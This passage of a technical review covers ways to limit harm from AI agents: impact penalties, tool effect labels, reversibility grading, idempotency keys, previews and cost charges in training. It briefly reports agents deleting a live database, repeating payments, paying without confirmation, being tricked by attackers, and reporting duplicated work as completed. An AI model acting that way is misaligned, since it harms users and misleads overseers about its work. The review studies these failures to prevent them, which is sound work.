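where $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are auxiliary measures of value between 0 and 1, and each bar marks the average the agent expects, given its beliefs about the hidden state of the world. Nayebi ranks this penalty above the task reward, so no gain on the task can buy a large impact, and proves that an ideal agent would then avoid irreversible first moves. The proof doesn't make the beliefs accurate. If an agent thinks there is a 2% chance that a folder contains something its owner needs, deleting the folder changes the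 expected value of that measure by only 0.02.

Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent takes in a row without human involvement, because a developer can count actions without observing the world. If experience shows that sequences of a given length carry very little risk, developers can raise the limit by one. The proposal addresses catastrophes that build up over thousands of actions and assumes that developers have already excluded single actions that cause harm. It would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the live database with one call.

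The objection with the most evidence is that the penalty makes agents less useful, since agents in both the grids and SafeLife stopped working when the weight was too high. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of good weights may be so narrow that a developer misses it and goes straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. The problem is worse in chaotic worlds, where almost any action eventually changes almost everything. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's action, so that changes that are equally likely either way cancel out, but in 2021 they knew of no working version.

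### Attempts with language models

The closest recent relative of these penalties comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They don't retrain the model. Instead, the harness collects several possible actions and chooses the one with the highest value of

$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|,$$

where $U$ is the main model's score for the action, each $q_i$ is a score from an overseer, such as a smaller model, and $a_0$ is a cautious default. The overseers' opinions replace the values $Q_i$, which nobody could calculate for an open-ended task.

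The method also adjusts its own weight. After each step, the harness sets

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the developer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a step with one violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. The weight holds steady when one step in ten is harmful, which is the target.

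Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that tempt players to lie, steal and betray. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. These are the averages for one game over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
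| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two fifths without reducing the reward, while the strictest reduced it by about a quarter. In a separate test on coding tasks, reviews by weaker models also kept the rate of unsafe code close to the chosen target.

The method solves the problem of choosing a weight if the harness receives feedback after each step on whether harm occurred, the default is harmless, and the overseers score harmful actions differently from the default. If they give both the same score, the penalty is zero whatever the weight. The method controls average harm, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it suits rare catastrophes less well. A company can't accept losing its database one time in twenty while it tunes the weight.

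*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a general measure only to assess agents. It estimates empowerment, roughly how much control an agent has over what happens next, to compare agents without setting them particular goals. Empowerment would make a poor penalty for side effects. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent could destroy one object and replace it with another, such as destroying a vase and putting a dish of sushi in its place, without changing its empowerment.

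AI companies seem to prefer naming the damage they want to prevent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes coding agents that were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. OpenAI also reports testing GPT-6 Astra for problems such as unauthorised transactions and data loss. *Task Success Is Not Enough* also uses specific checks. Each task has a fixed program that inspects the agent's actions for anything unauthorised. Such checks can catch the misdirected salary list only if someone thought of it beforehand.

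### Charging for impact and displaying it

An impact penalty changes the agent's reward, while a displayed impact score, like a displayed price, only gives the agent information. If the harness in the box example printed "this push removes five of the box's six possible positions" but didn't change the reward, the quick route would still score 45 and the careful route 43. An agent trained with a penalty of weight 6 would take the careful route even if it never saw the impact score.

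A language model may respond to the display anyway, but how much depends on the weight it already gives to the harm. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests this by showing agents an animal in their path and the price of avoiding it. Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. Showing the harm and the price didn't remove this preference, which the developers of a farm robot might not share.

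A bad measure does less harm when the score is only displayed to the agent than when training pushes the agent to exploit it. This advantage shrinks if the developer also tells the agent to keep the score low, since a mailbox agent could then do so by leaving the newsletters alone. A harness can avoid some of this trouble by displaying a fact about the next action, such as "these 900 messages cannot be restored", which doesn't require a general measure of impact.

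## Telling the agent what an action will change

An effect label, such as "read-only" or "destructive", is a coarse substitute for an impact score. The developer doesn't have to model the world or tune a penalty weight. But a label usually describes a whole tool, so a mail-deletion tool has the same label whether it deletes an expired coupon or a boarding pass.

In the experiments so far, labels have made little difference to how agents behave, but redesigning tools so that a repeated call does no harm has made a large difference.

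### The hints in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools on other people's servers. Since March 2025, it has let servers attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool.

| Hint | What "yes" means | Default if the hint is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things, as well as add them | Yes |
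| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same inputs changes nothing further | No |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside people or systems | Yes |

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. If $f$ maps the state before the action to the state after it, this means $f(f(x)) = f(x)$ for any state $x$. Archiving a particular message is idempotent, because archiving it again changes nothing. Sending a reply is not, because the recipient gets two copies if it is sent twice. An idempotent action, such as deleting a folder, can still do damage the first time.

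The hints are only advisory, and nothing in the protocol stops a server from marking a tool as read-only when it deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, warns developers never to base decisions about tools on hints from servers they don't trust. One of MCP's creators, Justin Spahr-Summers, asked early on how anyone could use a hint they couldn't trust. According to the project's review of the hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the designers compromised by letting each client, the software that connects to the server, decide how much weight to give them. For example, a company can reasonably rely on the hints from its own servers.

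The server sends the hints to the harness, which may never pass them to the model. The harness can use them to skip a confirmation for a read-only tool or to warn the user before a destructive one. When *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) first trained models to use tools, it gave them only each tool's name, description and inputs. The model can take the hints into account only if the harness copies them into the description.

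Many tools have no hints to copy. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the hints for 98,291 tools on 4,838 servers. About three quarters of the tools had at least one hint, but one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Of the other publishers' tools, 47% had no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools.

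The destructive hint matters only for tools that change something, and 12.9% of the tools in the census were outside the read-only group and had this hint set. A harness that follows the cautious defaults will therefore prompt users to confirm many harmless calls, while one that ignores them will let some destructive calls through.

### Grading actions by how easily they can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five reversibility classes that, unlike MCP's hints, distinguish changes the agent can reverse exactly from those it can only partly make up for. R0 is for calls that change nothing, R1 for changes the agent can reverse exactly, and R2 for changes it can reverse except for a small, agreed loss. Destructive changes inside a closed system generally belong in R3. R4 covers messages to outsiders and any call the system doesn't recognise. The class can also depend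 on the inputs, so a file tool in preview mode can have a lower class than the same tool making an edit.

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if it has a full record of that state and the authority to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An agent that emails a salary list to the wrong person therefore can't undo the mistake by deleting the message. Some impact penalties would miss this harm, as discussed earlier, but it falls under R4 in the reversibility classes.

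Even restorations that look simple can go wrong. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, someone else edited a file after the agent did. Restoring the agent's saved copy returned the file exactly to its starting state, but it also erased the other person's work.

People may disagree about how reversible a tool is. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility classes for 536 tools with AI assistance. They compared 481 of these with the classes that MCP's hints would imply, and 118 differed. But the draft isn't a reliable standard, because when Sufi reviewed 148 of its ratings, also with AI assistance, he agreed with only 75. He judged most of the other actions harder to undo than the draft had.

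Waghmare and Sufi also replayed old agent runs to see where a harness using the classes would have asked for approval. In 29 of the runs, an attacker had tricked the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action. A simple rule of asking before every write would have caught 18 of these actions, and the harness would have caught all 29. All 11 extra catches came from treating web visits as possible leaks of private data, not from the finer grading of writes. The classes didn't reduce interruptions either, since in 1,209 ordinary runs the harness would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times.

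Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use reversibility to block calls outright. For each tool that changes something, a person records which other tool can undo it, how sure they are of this, and what it would cost. Before the agent's call runs, the harness searches these records for a sequence of steps that would reverse it. An exact undo step scores the person's confidence, $w$, and a step that only compensates for the change scores

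$$w(1 - \text{loss}).$$

The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the harness blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. Suppose the person is 95% confident that a cancellation tool can reverse a booking. If the cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.10, the score is 0.855 and the booking goes ahead. If it counts as a loss of 0.25, the score is about 0.71 and the harness blocks the booking.

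Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The two stronger models lost points on airline tasks and more than 0.2 points on shop tasks, probably because the harness blocked some changes that customers wanted. The scores don't measure how much damage POLAR prevented, and the airline gains might come from blocking more tool calls in general rather than from judging reversibility well.

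### Training a model to use effect labels

The harness can instead show the model the labels and let it decide when to ask for confirmation. Kovalenko and Redchych tested this in EffectWorld, a simulated environment in which every tool has a declared effect. They call an action destructive if it can't be undone, such as sending an email. A program checks whether the agent asked for confirmation before each destructive call, read a record before changing it, and avoided repeating non-idempotent writes.

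They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on examples of office tasks done efficiently and according to these rules, mixed with public examples of tool use. On 498 similar office tasks, the original model completed 53% and made 94 destructive calls without confirmation. The first trained version completed 99% and made no such calls.

The models then faced 547 tasks in an online shop, using 17 tools that weren't in the training examples. A task counted as a success only if the agent also followed the safety rules.

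| Version of Qwen3-4B | Tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on efficient, safe examples | 82.6% | 24 |
| Trained with effect labels and some renamed tools | 83.9% | 19 |
| Trained with extra examples of declining | 73.9% | 64 |
| Trained further on pairs of good and bad actions | 67.1% | 5 |

The basic training cut the model's output in the shop from 336 to 121 tokens per task, and its unnecessary calls from 0.86 to 0.63. But the model more often paid, cancelled or refunded without getting confirmation, even though the prompt required it for anything irreversible.

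This problem is easy to miss because the overall success rate rose. The original model succeeded at 75% of the tasks that involved buying an item, while two versions with the basic training, which used slightly different public examples, succeeded at between 21% and 39%. In one example, the model paid without asking, then paid again when the user questioned the wording of its answer. Success at changing a delivery address also fell, from 88% to between 38% and 45%, because these two versions did not read the order first.

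Kovalenko and Redchych suspected that the model had learned to ask before using particular tools, rather than before doing anything irreversible. So they trained another version with the effect labels in the tool descriptions, and renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples. This version made 19 unconfirmed calls instead of 24, which could be chance. The share of purchases it made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, though the test included only 28 purchase tasks. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell which of them helped, if either did. They also didn't test the labels on the original model, which was already fairly careful.

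Other training changes had larger effects. Training the model on examples of declining requests that the available tools couldn't serve made it better at recognising such requests, but it then made 64 unconfirmed calls in the shop. Training on pairs of good and bad actions cut the number to 5, but the model also completed many fewer tasks.

Efficiency therefore carried over to new tools better than caution did. This may be because a redundant search looks much the same in an office as in a shop, while the model has to infer that placing an order is as irreversible as sending an email. Three other small models showed the same pattern, making 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed calls before training and 45, 6 and 39 after. These increases are weaker evidence than they seem, because before training those models completed at most 14% of the shop tasks and so had fewer chances to buy anything by mistake.

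All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and Kovalenko and Redchych ran each of the main training recipes only once. Larger models may generalise caution better. A developer who trains an agent to be efficient should still check how it behaves with destructive tools it hasn't seen before.

### Repeating an action that may already have happened

An agent can't learn from a label what has already happened. Suppose it asks a billing service to charge a customer \$40 and the request times out. The service may never have received the request, the request may still be in a queue, or the service may have charged the customer but its reply never arrived.

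Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how nine models handle this kind of uncertainty in simulated billing, mail and other services. The instructions said that each action should happen exactly once. These are the rates of duplicated actions for the six most capable models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5:

| What happened to the first request | Runs with a duplicate |
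|---|---|
| The service acted, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The service acted, but returned an error | 8% |
| The request was delayed and took effect later | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The models usually looked for the missing charge before trying again. This works if the first request has taken effect, but fails if it is still in the queue, because the agent finds no charge and sends a second request, and the service processes both. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success message and has no reason to investigate.

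Li proves that better reasoning can't fully solve the problem of delayed requests. If a request was lost, the agent must send another to finish the task, but if it is only delayed, sending another causes a duplicate. The agent can't tell which has happened until the first request takes effect, so an agent that always finishes the task when a request is lost will sometimes charge twice when one is delayed. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In a test with delays of up to two hours, a policy of waiting an hour before checking got the right result in 84% of runs and took 50 simulated minutes on average.

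Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, describes the general problem. Let $h$ and $h'$ be two possible histories, $O$ what the agent can observe, and $A$ the set of safe next actions. The agent is stuck when

$$O(h) = O(h') \quad\text{and}\quad A(h) \cap A(h') = \varnothing.$$

The two histories look identical to the agent, but no action is safe in both. A developer can either give the agent information that distinguishes them or change the tool so that one action is safe in both.

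An idempotency key lets an agent safely retry a payment request, whether the first attempt was lost or delayed. The key is a unique code, such as "invoice-917", that the agent or harness attaches to the request. If the service receives another request with the same key, it returns the first result instead of charging again.

When Li changed the services so that every such write accepted a key, four models attached one in 98% of runs without any other prompting. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. When requests were delayed, the agents also finished sooner, in 0.9 simulated minutes instead of 2.9. The remaining duplicates happened when an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the retry.

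The harness can avoid these mistakes by creating the keys itself. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes each key from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and the time period. The *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes it from selected inputs and, by default, returns the saved result for any repeat within 24 hours. But a key based only on the inputs could block a second identical purchase that the user wanted, and one that includes the time period could change between an attempt and its retry.

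Labels were much less effective than keys at preventing duplicates in Li's experiment. Adding a "not idempotent" warning to each write left the duplicate rate about the same, at 24% compared with 22% without it. Most of the models probably didn't need to be told that a second charge would be a mistake, but lacked information about whether the first had gone through. Information about how quickly a service's records update was more useful, and removing it raised the duplicate rate from 22% to 34%.

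Telling an agent that a safeguard is in place can also make it less careful. Li tested a safeguard and told the agent that the safeguard would run a check before any identical retry. With this message, GPT-6 Sol referred 3% of delayed requests to a human operator instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The safeguard couldn't detect delayed requests either.

### Previews before a call and reports after it

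A preview, or dry run, shows what a particular call would do without doing it. For the mailbox, it could list the 900 messages that a deletion would remove, including the boarding pass, which a label on the deletion tool can't do.

Trofimov and Novikov propose price quotes and dry runs as ways to catch mistakes before they take effect, but don't test either method. In their example, an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the agent €100 over budget, and it can cancel only the hotel. If it had asked for quotes first, it could have added up the prices before buying anything.

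According to Wang, the *Agent-First Tool API* also includes a preview step, but Wang's own experiments don't test previews. Waghmare and Sufi ran two file previews and confirmed that neither changed the files. This shows that those previews were safe to run, but not that reading them would improve an agent's decisions.

Previews have limits. They take an extra call, which a budget on calls should exempt like any other required check. The mailbox may change between the preview and the deletion. Wang tested a remedy for outdated information in general, in which the service rejects a change if the record has changed since the agent read it. Some effects can't be previewed, such as how someone will respond to an offer.

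Reports given after a tool call have been tested more than those given before it. Wang gave three models the same tasks and faults but varied the tools' interfaces. In some runs, the tool's reply was wrong about whether the task had succeeded. Letting the agent check the actual result reduced false final claims by an average of 27.8 percentage points. The reduction was 48 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious about claiming success.

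Wang also found that interfaces with clearer rules about effects reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 points and unsafe changes, such as those based on outdated records, by 50.0 points. Besides giving the agent more information, these interfaces prevented duplicates and rejected outdated changes themselves, so the results don't show what the information would have achieved alone. Wang also deliberately caused the faults that each feature was meant to handle, so the benefits in ordinary use would depend on how often such faults occur.

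A report comes too late to prevent the first mistake, but it can stop the agent from repeating it and give the owner a chance to recover something. The report has to be up to date, though. In Li's tests, agents duplicated 13% of the writes they had no way to check, compared with 28% of those they could check against immediately updated records. The most capable models usually asked the human operator when they had nothing to check, but when they could check, they often trusted a record that didn't yet show a delayed request.

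The agent may not tell the user about the mistake either. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. So the harness should keep its own record of what each call changed and show that to the user, rather than rely on the agent's summary.

MCP's hints can't yet include this kind of detail, because they describe a tool rather than the result of a particular call. A working group with members from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies is considering whether to allow hints on tool results and whether to generate some hints when the tool is called.

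## Charging for costs during training

Effect labels and previews describe what an action will do, whereas a charge during training gives an agent a reason to use fewer resources. Researchers have used such charges to cut some agents' tool calls by two thirds or more, often with little loss of accuracy. But those agents used tools for searching and running code, which could do no damage in the tests. Where actions can do damage, the same charge can teach an agent to skip a check that prevents a rare accident.

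### Choosing a price or a limit

The simplest method is the charged cost described earlier, with a fixed price $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[C],$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task, $C$ is the cost of a run, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over runs. The developer has to choose $\lambda$ in advance, which is hard.

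In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer instead chooses a limit $d$ on the average cost:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d.$$

The usual way to solve this problem is to turn the limit back into a price, called a multiplier, and adjust it during training. After each batch of runs, the training program sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar C - d)\big),$$

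where $\bar C$ is the average cost in the batch and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Overman and Bayati's harness adjusts its penalty weight in much the same way. Suppose the limit is 5 calls, $\eta$ is 0.01 and the charge starts at zero:

| Update | Average calls in the batch | Calculation | New charge per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 + 0.01 × (9 − 5) | 0.04 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.04 + 0.01 × (7 − 5) | 0.06 |
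| 3 | 4 | 0.06 + 0.01 × (4 − 5) | 0.05 |

The charge rises while the agent averages more than the limit of 5 calls and falls while it averages fewer. If the charge settles above zero, the agent is averaging exactly 5 calls.

An average can hide large overruns, because an agent that makes 1 call on half its tasks and 9 on the rest also averages 5. An agent trained with several budgets could likewise overspend on the small ones and make up for it on the large ones. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, by Lamb and colleagues, avoids both problems by limiting how often the agent may exceed each budget $b$:

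$$P(C > b) \le \delta \quad\text{for every } b.$$

Each budget has its own multiplier. The researchers cap the charge so that a success that exceeds the budget never scores lower than a failure that stays within it. Because of this cap, the agent may still exceed a budget more often than the permitted rate $\delta$.

### When a charge removes a useful check

Suppose a mailbox agent can look inside a folder before deleting it. Checking raises its chance of success from 80% to 88%, and a success earns a reward of 1. If training subtracts a charge $\lambda$ for each check, the expected reward is $0.88 - \lambda$ with the check and 0.80 without it, so the agent learns to skip the check whenever the charge is above 0.08. This is the right habit if the check's actual cost is above 0.08 and nothing else is at stake.

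With a multiplier, the charge keeps rising as long as the agent exceeds its limit on calls. Once the charge passes 0.08, the agent stops running the check, even though nobody decided to remove it.

Suppose that one unchecked deletion in 500 destroys something irreplaceable, such as the only copy of a contract. The loss is as bad as losing 100 successes, and the check always prevents it. The training score depends only on whether the promotional mail is gone, so the loss doesn't lower it. The developer charges 0.10 for the check, its real cost.

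| Average per run | Check first | Skip the check |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Cost of checking | −0.10 | 0 |
| **Score in training** | **0.78** | **0.80** |
| Loss from accidents | 0 | −0.20 |
| **Value to the owner** | **0.78** | **0.60** |

Before its cost is subtracted, the check is worth 0.28 per run to the owner but only 0.08 in the training score. If its true cost is between those figures, charging the agent that cost teaches it to skip a check that benefits the owner. At a cost of 0.10 per run, skipping the check over 1,000 runs raises the training score by 20 and leaves the owner 180 worse off.

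Pricing calls more accurately won't help, because the price in this example is already correct. The developer could penalise accidents in the reward, perhaps with an impact penalty, but accidents would rarely occur in training. Even if the agent never checked, about 97% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no accident. It is safer to exempt required checks from the charge, or to have the harness block any deletion that the agent hasn't checked first.

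### Charging only for correct answers

In the best-known method for language-model agents, the charge applies only to correct answers. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, call it OTC, for "optimal tool calls". One version sets

$$\text{reward} = \text{correct} \times \cos\!\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m+c}\right),$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0, $m$ is the number of calls, and $c$ controls how fast the reward falls. With $c = 4$, a correct answer scores 1.00 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.50 with four. A wrong answer always scores 0.

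Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two parts instead of multiplying them, and found that the model earned more by making fewer calls without answering correctly. Suppose one search raises the chance of success on a hard question from 5% to 15%. Not searching scores higher if the parts are added (1.05 against about 1.02), but searching scores higher if they are multiplied (0.13 against 0.05).

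They compared OTC with training that rewarded only correct answers. The first four rows are for questions the agent could research with a search tool, and the last two are for competition mathematics with a code tool:

| Model and test | Without the charge: accuracy, calls | With the charge: accuracy, calls |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, Natural Questions | 44.9%, 3.28 | 44.6%, 1.04 |
| 7 billion, HotpotQA | 38.0%, 3.74 | 38.3%, 1.46 |
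| 3 billion, Natural Questions | 40.3%, 1.74 | 35.5%, 1.01 |
| 3 billion, HotpotQA | 27.9%, 1.72 | 26.0%, 1.03 |
| 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 36.7%, 2.1 | 36.7%, 0.7 |
| 7 billion, AIME 2025 | 26.7%, 2.1 | 23.3%, 0.8 |

The larger model's score barely fell on the search questions, and its drop on AIME 2025 was one problem out of 30. The smaller model lost nearly five points on Natural Questions. It instead gained four points there, while its calls fell from 1.43 to 1.01, when trained with a different algorithm and a version of OTC that compares the number of calls in each attempt with the fewest known to solve the question. The charge may not explain all of the drop in searches, because the researchers also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when necessary.

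*AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reran OTC on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of one tool call. It reports that accuracy consistently fell, in one case by 14.2%. Its own method, which penalises tool calls according to difficulty, cut calls by 44.4% and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 6.6 points, equivalent to two more problems solved.

Under OTC, which multiplies the reward, skipping the mailbox check still scores higher than making it. If the check takes one call, checking scores 0.88 × 0.87, or about 0.76, and skipping it scores 0.80. Checking would score higher only if it raised the success rate above 92%.

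### Charging less on hard questions

Several newer methods charge the agent less on questions it finds hard. They build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model attempt each question several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

*Learning When Not to Act* points out that agents trained with tools rarely attempt a question without them, so training has little evidence about which calls were necessary. Its method therefore forbids tools in at least 2 of every 16 attempts. It then multiplies the reward of an attempt that used tools by

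$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-k(m-m_{\min})},$$

where $d$ is the share of attempts that failed, $m$ is the number of calls, $m_{\min}$ is the fewest calls in any correct attempt, and $k$ sets the strength of the charge. With $k = 1$, take a correct attempt that made two more calls than necessary. If 14 of the 16 attempts were correct, it keeps 24% of its reward. If only 2 were correct, it keeps 89%.

These are the averages for models trained with ordinary GRPO and with this method. The search score gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one.

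| Model and test | GRPO: score, calls | New method: score, calls |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, search questions | 46.8, 2.87 | 51.6, 2.08 |
| 7 billion, mathematics | 60.2, 0.96 | 63.5, 0.99 |
| 3 billion, search questions | 36.3, 2.54 | 42.9, 2.01 |
| 3 billion, mathematics | 51.7, 1.13 | 55.0, 0.97 |

Training reduced the larger model's tool calls only on the search questions. On primary-school arithmetic problems, it still averaged 1.01 calls per problem after training, although the original model solved 90.2% of them without tools. The charge can't account for all of the increase in scores, because the method also changes how strongly training weights individual tokens.

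Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, keep accuracy and economy apart for longer. Their model answers questions about images and can run code or search. The training program compares all the attempts for accuracy, but compares only the correct ones for economy, and it adds the two results with a smaller weight on economy. The share of questions on which the model used tools fell from 98% under ordinary GRPO to 2%, and accuracy rose. The weight mattered:

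| Weight on economy | Fine visual detail | Reasoning about charts | Mathematics with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7% | 51.0% | 76.9% |
| 0.10 | 88.0% | 52.7% | 77.4% |
| 0.15 | 91.1% | 54.1% | 78.0% |
| 0.20 | 87.4% | 51.5% | 77.2% |

Yan and colleagues argue that a single combined reward fails because GRPO divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose half the attempts are correct and the charge is 0.02 per call. The spread is then about 0.5. After the division, a correct answer is worth about 2 and saving two calls is worth only 0.08, so the charge hardly affects what the model learns.

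The opposite happens when every attempt is correct. If half of them make one call and half make three, the spread is only 0.02, and saving two calls is worth 2, as much as a correct answer was in the previous case. The size of the charge cancels out, so even a tiny one pushes the agent hard towards fewer calls. Training programs can avoid this by leaving out the division by the spread, as Lamb and colleagues did.

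Reducing the penalty for costs on hard questions protects accuracy, but the agent then faces the largest penalties on tasks it already completes reliably. Deleting promotional mail may look like such a task, because the folder is nearly always empty afterwards. Checking the folder's contents first would then add almost nothing to the score, and these methods would discourage it most strongly.

### Why an early charge can stop an agent from using tools

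An agent that has just started training often uses tools badly. Searching might raise its success rate only from 20% to 24%, although with practice it could raise it to 60%. If success earns a reward of 1 and each search deducts 0.05, an attempt with one search earns 0.19 on average and an attempt without a search earns 0.20, so the agent learns to stop searching. It then has few or no attempts from which to learn what a good search could achieve, and removing the charge later may not bring the searches back.

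*Learning When Not to Act* makes this argument against strong penalties early in training. In its experiments, a moderate penalty raised accuracy, while very large ones lowered it. The comparison model in *CARE-PO*, which drifted towards making no calls, may have had the same problem.

One remedy is to start with no charge and raise it later. A multiplier that starts at zero does this automatically, although it can rise quickly if the agent exceeds its budget from the start. Conditional rewards can also delay the charge. Yan and colleagues' method rewards saving calls only when at least two attempts at a question are correct, so an agent that gets everything wrong has no incentive to save them. In *Learning When Not to Act*, changing the strength of the charge made little difference for about the first 25 training steps, when accuracy was still low.

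Another approach is to make some calls free. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) adds

$$-\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\ n-B)}{B}$$

to the reward, where $n$ is the number of calls, $B$ is an allowance and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the charge. If the allowance is four calls, the first four cost nothing and a sixth brings the total charge to half of $\alpha$. A separate part of the reward gives credit for making the calls in a reference solution. If the developer includes the folder check in that solution and allows for it in $B$, the agent has a reason to make it and pays nothing for it. For requests that need no tools, the agent earns 1 for making no calls and 0 otherwise.

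### Charging for long reasoning

Developers also charge models for the tokens they write while reasoning. DAPO, a training method that Lamb and colleagues adapt to agents, lets a model write freely up to a threshold and then raises the charge in a straight line. For a response of $\ell$ tokens, the charge is

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\ell-(L-s)}{s}\right)\right),$$

where $L$ is the maximum length and $s$ is the stretch over which the charge rises. With a maximum of 20,000 tokens and a stretch of 4,000, the first 16,000 tokens are free, a response of 18,000 costs 0.5, and one of 20,000 or more costs 1.

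Training can greatly shorten a model's reasoning without lowering its accuracy. *TACLer* (2026) trained a model on a tailored sequence of mathematics problems and cut the length of its reasoning by 42.7%, while its average accuracy rose by 11.2%. The comparison is with the model before this training, so the accuracy gain doesn't show that shorter reasoning is better. *Learning When Not to Act* reviews earlier work which found that applying the same penalty rate to every problem often hurts performance on harder problems, which need longer reasoning.

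It is also unclear which reasoning steps the shortening methods remove. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) notes that very little research had compared how these methods change a model's behaviour. A model could use fewer tokens by cutting repetition or by no longer checking its work, and a token count would not show which it had done.

A length penalty can even protect reasoning. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, used another model to score open-ended answers, and found that their model learned to write longer and longer answers without reasoning more. They therefore penalised it when the answer was much longer than the reasoning before it. The penalty began when the difference exceeded 512 tokens and reached its maximum at 2,048. The model can then write a long answer without penalty only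 if its reasoning is also long, though it could pad the reasoning.

### Training with the budget in the prompt

An agent trained with a fixed charge learns the same habit for every task. To make the agent adapt, developers can vary the budget during training, state it in the prompt, and base the reward on whether the agent stayed within it.

Lamb and colleagues did this with models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most of their tests used AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday digital tasks by writing programs that call simulated apps. On every turn, the agent saw its total and remaining budget in turns, calls or tokens.

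Showing the budget to the original models helped little. With 36 turns, the largest budget tested, the 9-billion-parameter model finished 37% of tasks within budget and the 4-billion-parameter model finished 19%. Models that saw the same display during training but were rewarded only for success did better, but they still complied poorly and used about the same amount whatever the budget was. Models trained with the more effective budget rewards finished more tasks within budget, and generally used more turns and tokens when the budget was larger. This held for budgets they hadn't seen in training and, under turn budgets, it also held on a different set of personal-assistant tasks.

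The second group is the most informative. It had the information and plenty of practice with it but no reason to use it, and the information hardly changed its spending.

The researchers compared several reward rules. This table shows how far each fell short, on average, of the best rule at each budget, measured by the share of tasks completed within budget:

| Reward rule | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
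| Multiplier for overspending, plus a charge for its size | 2.9 points |
| 1 for success within budget, 0 for anything else | 3.3 points |
| Success minus half the share of the budget used | 3.8 points |
| −1 for any overspending | 6.0 points |
| Multiplier for overspending alone | 7.5 points |
| Success, with the run stopped at the limit | 7.6 points |

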